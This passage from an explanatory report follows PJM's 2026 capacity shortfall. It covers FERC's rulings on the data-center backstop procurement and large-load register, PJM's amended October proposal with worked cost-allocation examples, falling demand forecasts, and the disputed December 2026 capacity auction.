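| Extend the price collar for two years | Approved by FERC in April | Met |
| Count only verified demand | Stricter forecast in January 2026 and a planned registry | Largely met |
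| Finish connection studies within 150 days | Backstop plants go through the standard process | Not part of the plan |
| Reform the market for the May 2027 auction | Three options, no decision | Unfinished |

The size of the purchase is consistent with the administration's promise of more than $15 billion of new plants. At the roughly $3,000 per kilowatt that Lahvis and colleagues cite for gas, 6,831 megawatts would cost more than $20 billion to build. But the target covers only the shortage in one delivery year. PJM had originally aimed for about 14.9 gigawatts, according to Developments Today's *PJM accelerates a high-stakes power procurement*, and PJM's board expected large loads to add about 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038. The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, warned PJM to be "under no illusions" that one purchase would be enough. The group also said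 state programs to buy clean power for data centers could not be ready to take part in 2026.

The board tried to limit the effect of later growth. From 2029/2030, PJM would leave large loads beyond the 2028/2029 forecast out of the capacity auction until they had enough new supply, and could cut their power first in a shortage. In January, the board had refused to remove data centers from the auction because this would shift costs to existing customers. The new rule avoids much of that problem because it covers only growth beyond the forecast, but it therefore does not apply to the 21,470 megawatts of data center demand already in the forecast, which the monitor estimates added $6.3 billion to the cost of the July auction.

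The administration had promised that data centers would pay for new plants whether or not they used the power. PJM's plan guarantees payment to the plants but can't ensure that data centers provide the money. If a data center developer cancels a project before signing a contract to pay, other customers in the area could have to pay the developer's share of the top-up until 2043.

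## August to December 2026: federal regulators rule on the plan

PJM needed FERC's approval for two connected plans. The first was the backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity. Under the second, PJM would keep a register of large loads. Before PJM called on other customers in a shortage, utilities would have to cut power to new large loads that brought no capacity. FERC accepted the backstop procurement on 29 September but suspended it for five months. On 9 October, it approved the register and rejected most of the rest of the second plan.

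### The order of 29 September

PJM had planned to start taking offers for new capacity the next day. Instead, according to Troutman Energy Report, FERC opened a hearing on three parts of the plan: how PJM would divide the cost, what would happen if a utility that owns power lines left PJM, and how much collateral suppliers would have to post. In this "paper hearing," participants argue in writing instead of calling witnesses. FERC also opened a section 206 case so it could order changes itself.

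Five months is the longest suspension the Federal Power Act allows. After that, the rules would take effect even if the hearing was unfinished, and PJM could commit to new plants until 2043 before anyone knew who would pay for them. FERC encouraged PJM to bypass the hearing by filing a new proposal under section 205 that addressed the commission's concerns.

FERC's concerns centered on cost allocation (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM had acknowledged that the plan would succeed only if states acted to protect their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). If nobody assigned an area's share of the cost to particular customers, PJM would charge everyone there. That could easily have happened, because state rate cases are slow. Ohio, for example, took 14 months to decide on AEP Ohio's data center tariff.

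The Trump administration sided with FERC. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), Deputy Secretary James Danly said the changes FERC wanted would prevent "unjust cost shifts onto existing customers." The department supported an urgent purchase that would make large users pay for new plants and rely on accurate demand figures.

### The chair's criticism

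FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation at PJM a "mess" when the purchase was delayed. On 23 July she had given PJM's members until the end of September to agree on credible reforms to how PJM makes decisions. If they failed, FERC would use "the full extent of our legal authority" to impose reforms, according to E&E News' *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction*. In August, FERC offered to help the members settle their disputes. "We simply cannot have a market that falls short," Swett said in comments published on FERC's *PJM Reforms* page.

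She had reason to complain. PJM's members had failed to agree in November 2025, and its board had overruled them when they did agree in June 2026. But pressure to move quickly had also contributed to the problem. After Swett objected to PJM's original date of March 2027, the board moved the purchase up to September, which left FERC two months to review it. FERC's suspension pushed the purchase back to March.

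### The plan to cut new data centers first

The register would cover new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. It would record each customer's location and whether it had its own power supply, according to Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. Utilities would have to provide the information, which PJM would use to improve its forecasts and divide the cost of the backstop.

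PJM also wanted utilities to start offering Interim Resource Adequacy Service in June 2027. The service would apply to new large loads that had not brought enough capacity and that PJM could not serve without falling below its reliability standard. These customers could still connect, but in a shortage they would have to reduce their use of the grid before PJM called on customers it already pays to cut demand.

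Suppose PJM is 3,000 megawatts short on a hot afternoon, and new data centers without their own capacity are using 2,500 megawatts. Utilities would cut that demand first, leaving PJM to find only 500 megawatts from its existing programs. Without the new service, PJM would have to find all 3,000 megawatts elsewhere, and households would face a higher risk of blackouts.

Data centers would be paid for verified cuts in their power use, at a rate approved by FERC. Under Conboy's July letter for PJM's board, states would decide who would fund the payments and whether particular data centers could claim or waive them. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 per megawatt-hour, a 500-megawatt data center that shut down for 20 hours would receive $10 million. If a state spread that cost over all customers, households would help pay the data center to stop using power during a shortage it had helped cause.

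A data center could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity. PJM planned to compare the data center's demand with the new plant's full size, before any discount for breakdowns. A 500-megawatt gas plant could match a 500-megawatt data center, although at a rating of 79 percent the plant would supply only 395 megawatts of credited capacity. The market monitor had wanted a stricter test, requiring credited capacity to cover the data center's demand plus a reserve margin.

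### The order of 9 October

FERC accepted PJM's register and its definition of a large load but rejected the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC found that the rejected proposals either appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or had not been shown to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

The jurisdictional problem arises because most data centers are retail customers, and states regulate retail service. PJM can use its wholesale market to pay customers who volunteer to cut their demand. The interim service would have gone further by requiring utilities to impose cuts on particular retail customers. PJM tried to respect state authority by leaving funding decisions to the states, but a federal tariff would still have imposed the obligation to create the service.

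Critics had already objected that PJM's first idea in 2025 was discriminatory, because it also treated new data centers differently from existing ones. PJM could argue that the newer data centers had connected when there was no spare capacity, but it had to prove that this justified treating them differently. FERC found that PJM had not proved this, so a better-supported proposal could still succeed.

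Utility Dive's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) appeared three days after the Department of Energy urged PJM to let large users "build, bring, or buy" their own capacity. The department and FERC did not necessarily disagree about that goal. A data center can still contract for a new plant, but FERC rejected the rules that would have given it protection from early power cuts in return.

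States could require similar cuts through their own rates. New Jersey's 2026 law already requires data centers to commit to some flexibility in their power use. But if Virginia set no such requirement, New Jersey could not make data centers there cut back during a shortage that affected both states. FERC's separate transmission cases offer another way to get these cuts, because customers that choose interruptible transmission service agree to them.

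### PJM's amended purchase

PJM followed FERC's suggestion and filed a new backstop proposal on 29 October. The table compares it with the July version, using the terms in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

| Term | July proposal | October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding | 30 September to 21 October 2026 | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
| Results | By 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |
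| Amount to buy | 6,831 MW, less new contracts and commitments to cut demand | Recalculated shortfall, less qualifying contracts |
| Starting point for measuring growth | Forecast for summer 2026 | Actual summer 2026 peak |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW | A lower uniform rate |
| Leaving PJM | Utility pays its remaining share in advance | Supplier stays responsible for the rest of the term |
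| Limit on average price | $555 per megawatt-day | Unchanged |

Lower collateral would make the purchase cheaper for suppliers and their customers. For example, if PJM cut the requirement from $1.5 million to $1 million per megawatt, and banks charged 2 percent a year to guarantee the collateral, suppliers would save about $68 million a year on a 6,831-megawatt purchase. But if one supplier went bankrupt, the others would have less protection. For a plant with a 15-year contract at $555 per megawatt-day, $1 million per megawatt would cover the full top-up only if the auction price averaged at least $372 per megawatt-day.

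Under the exit rule proposed in October, suppliers that leave PJM would keep paying the charges as they arose. PJM would not have to calculate in advance what a departing utility owes, which nobody can know because the top-up depends on auction prices up to 2043. It would still need a way to collect from companies that were no longer members, which is one reason to hold collateral.

PJM also removed the July exception for some city-owned and cooperative utilities. Areas can still avoid the backstop through programs that reduce peak demand, but they must commit to them for at least five years. PJM gave developers more time to correct incomplete offers and relaxed the requirement to prove rights to a site for those whose projects it is already studying.

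The later date gives data centers more time to sign private contracts but leaves developers less time to build. If PJM keeps its original deadline of 1 June 2032, a winner announced in May 2027 will have about five years to open a plant, instead of five and a half. That could exclude some gas plants, since large ones can take five to seven years.

The usual 60-day notice period for the October filing ends on 28 December. Approval by then would leave PJM two months to prepare for bidding.

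### Dividing the cost between two zones

The new starting point changes who pays when data centers open late. Suppose two zones share a 1,000-megawatt purchase. At a contract price of $555 per megawatt-day and an auction price of $325, the top-up is $84 million a year. Suppose also that PJM had forecast that large loads in each zone would use 1,000 megawatts in summer 2026 and 2,000 in 2028, but half of Zone A's first 1,000 megawatts opened late.

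| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load demand forecast for summer 2026 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Actual demand at the summer 2026 peak | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Forecast for 2028/2029 | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Growth under the July method | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Yearly charge under the July method | $42 million | $42 million |
| Growth under the October method | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Yearly charge under the October method | $50 million | $34 million |

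The October method includes the 500 megawatts that opened late, which the July method would have missed. The forecast counted them as present in 2026, so they were not part of the growth after that year, even though PJM still needed capacity to serve them.

PJM also proposes to base suppliers' charges on large-load growth. If Zone A has 10,000 megawatts of peak demand and the state gives no instructions, a home with a 3-kilowatt peak share would have paid about $12.60 a year under the July plan. Under the October plan, it should pay nothing if its supplier serves no new large loads. If one supplier serves both the home and the data centers, PJM charges that supplier, and the state still has to make sure the data centers pay.

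This is a better default for households than charging everyone by peak share. But the final figure is still a forecast, even though PJM will require utilities to report only "firm" growth.

### From 6,800 megawatts to 630

Utilities had cut their large-load forecasts by the time PJM revised its plan. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would be 91 percent below the original target.

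PJM's shortfall is the capacity it needs minus the capacity it has bought, so a modest change in the forecast can change the shortfall substantially. Jefferies' estimate implies that PJM would need about 6,200 megawatts less than it estimated in July. That is less than 4 percent of the forecast summer peak of roughly 165,000 megawatts, but it would eliminate nearly all of the shortfall.

| | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
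|---|---|---|
| Yearly top-up at an auction price of $325 | $574 million | $53 million |
| Total top-up over 15 years | $8.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Collateral at July's rate | $10.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Construction cost at $3,000 per kilowatt | $20 billion | $1.9 billion |

FERC's delay may therefore have saved customers money. Under the September timetable, PJM would have started from the shortfall in the July auction and could have committed to thousands of megawatts of capacity that newer forecasts didn't support. The October plan recalculates the shortfall before PJM chooses the winners.

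The lower forecasts would probably not have reduced the price in the July auction, because PJM would still have been 630 megawatts short and the price would still have reached the $325 cap. But that auction covered only one year, and the same kind of forecasting error can be expensive in a 15-year purchase.

However, Jefferies' figure is the low end of what PJM might buy, and it covers only 2028/2029. Data centers that miss that year may open in 2030 and still need the plants. If PJM buys 630 megawatts and demand then grows as its board expected in July, the region could face another shortage with little new capacity under construction. PJM could reduce the risk of overbuying by purchasing smaller amounts as data centers commit, but power plant developers would have to start early enough to meet the demand.

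The new cost allocation also gives utilities a reason to be cautious about reporting growth. In the two-zone example, suppose Zone A's utility lowers its 2028 forecast by 500 megawatts. PJM then buys 500 megawatts instead of 1,000 (leaving the reserve margin out of the calculation), and each zone pays $21 million. Zone A saves $29 million a year, but if the data centers open anyway, customers across PJM share the higher risk of blackouts.

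This does not show that utilities lowered their forecasts to avoid charges, but they have an incentive to do so, so PJM should check reports that look too low as well as too high. It could compare the register with signed contracts, construction progress and the demand it later measures. If data centers paid for the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, others would pay less when a forecast proved too high.

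### Exelon asks for later auctions

On 3 November, the utility company Exelon asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" capacity auction (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). A prompt auction takes place shortly before the delivery year instead of up to three years ahead. PJM could see which data centers were operating or nearly finished before deciding how much capacity to buy for 2028/2029.

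The autumn forecast cuts strengthen the case for this change, as does the accuracy of PJM's six-month forecast for July 2025.

Holding the auction closer to the delivery year would give developers less notice, but even three years is too little time to build many gas plants. Such a "prompt" auction could work if long-term contracts paid for new plants and the auction covered only the remaining need.

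It also would not guarantee lower bills. PJM held its July 2024 and July 2025 auctions only about 10 months before delivery, and both produced very high prices. Suppliers that offer households fixed prices for several years would know less about their future capacity costs, so they might charge more to cover the risk.

Because Exelon filed a complaint, it also has to meet the stricter test of section 206.

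### The December auction

PJM scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/2030, for 9 to 15 December 2026. The extended price collar sets a ceiling of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91 per megawatt-day, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits* (Liu, 2026). At the ceiling, a home that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $30.80 a month for capacity, roughly $1.20 more than in 2028/2029. The ceiling matches the result of PJM's usual conversion of the cap, using a gas turbine rating of 76 percent.

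State consumer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that a December auction would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*. On 27 November, the advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction. They argued, Liu reports, that PJM's rules wrongly make PJM buy capacity for AI data centers that may never open.

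The monitor estimated that data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the July auction, and removing them from the December forecast could save a similar amount. A shorter delay could also lower costs, because PJM normally publishes a new forecast in January, and the last January forecast was lower than the one used in the auction a month earlier.

Removing data centers from the forecast would be riskier if they still received the same service as everyone else. In July, PJM's board planned to leave later large loads out of the auction while cutting their power early in a shortage, but FERC rejected the rules for those cuts. If PJM left the data centers out of the auction and they opened anyway, other customers would pay less for capacity but share the risk of running short.

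A targeted reduction would carry less of that risk but save less money. PJM could remove projects that lack firm commitments and keep those likely to open. As of 7 December, two days before bidding was due to start, FERC had not ruled on the request for a delay.
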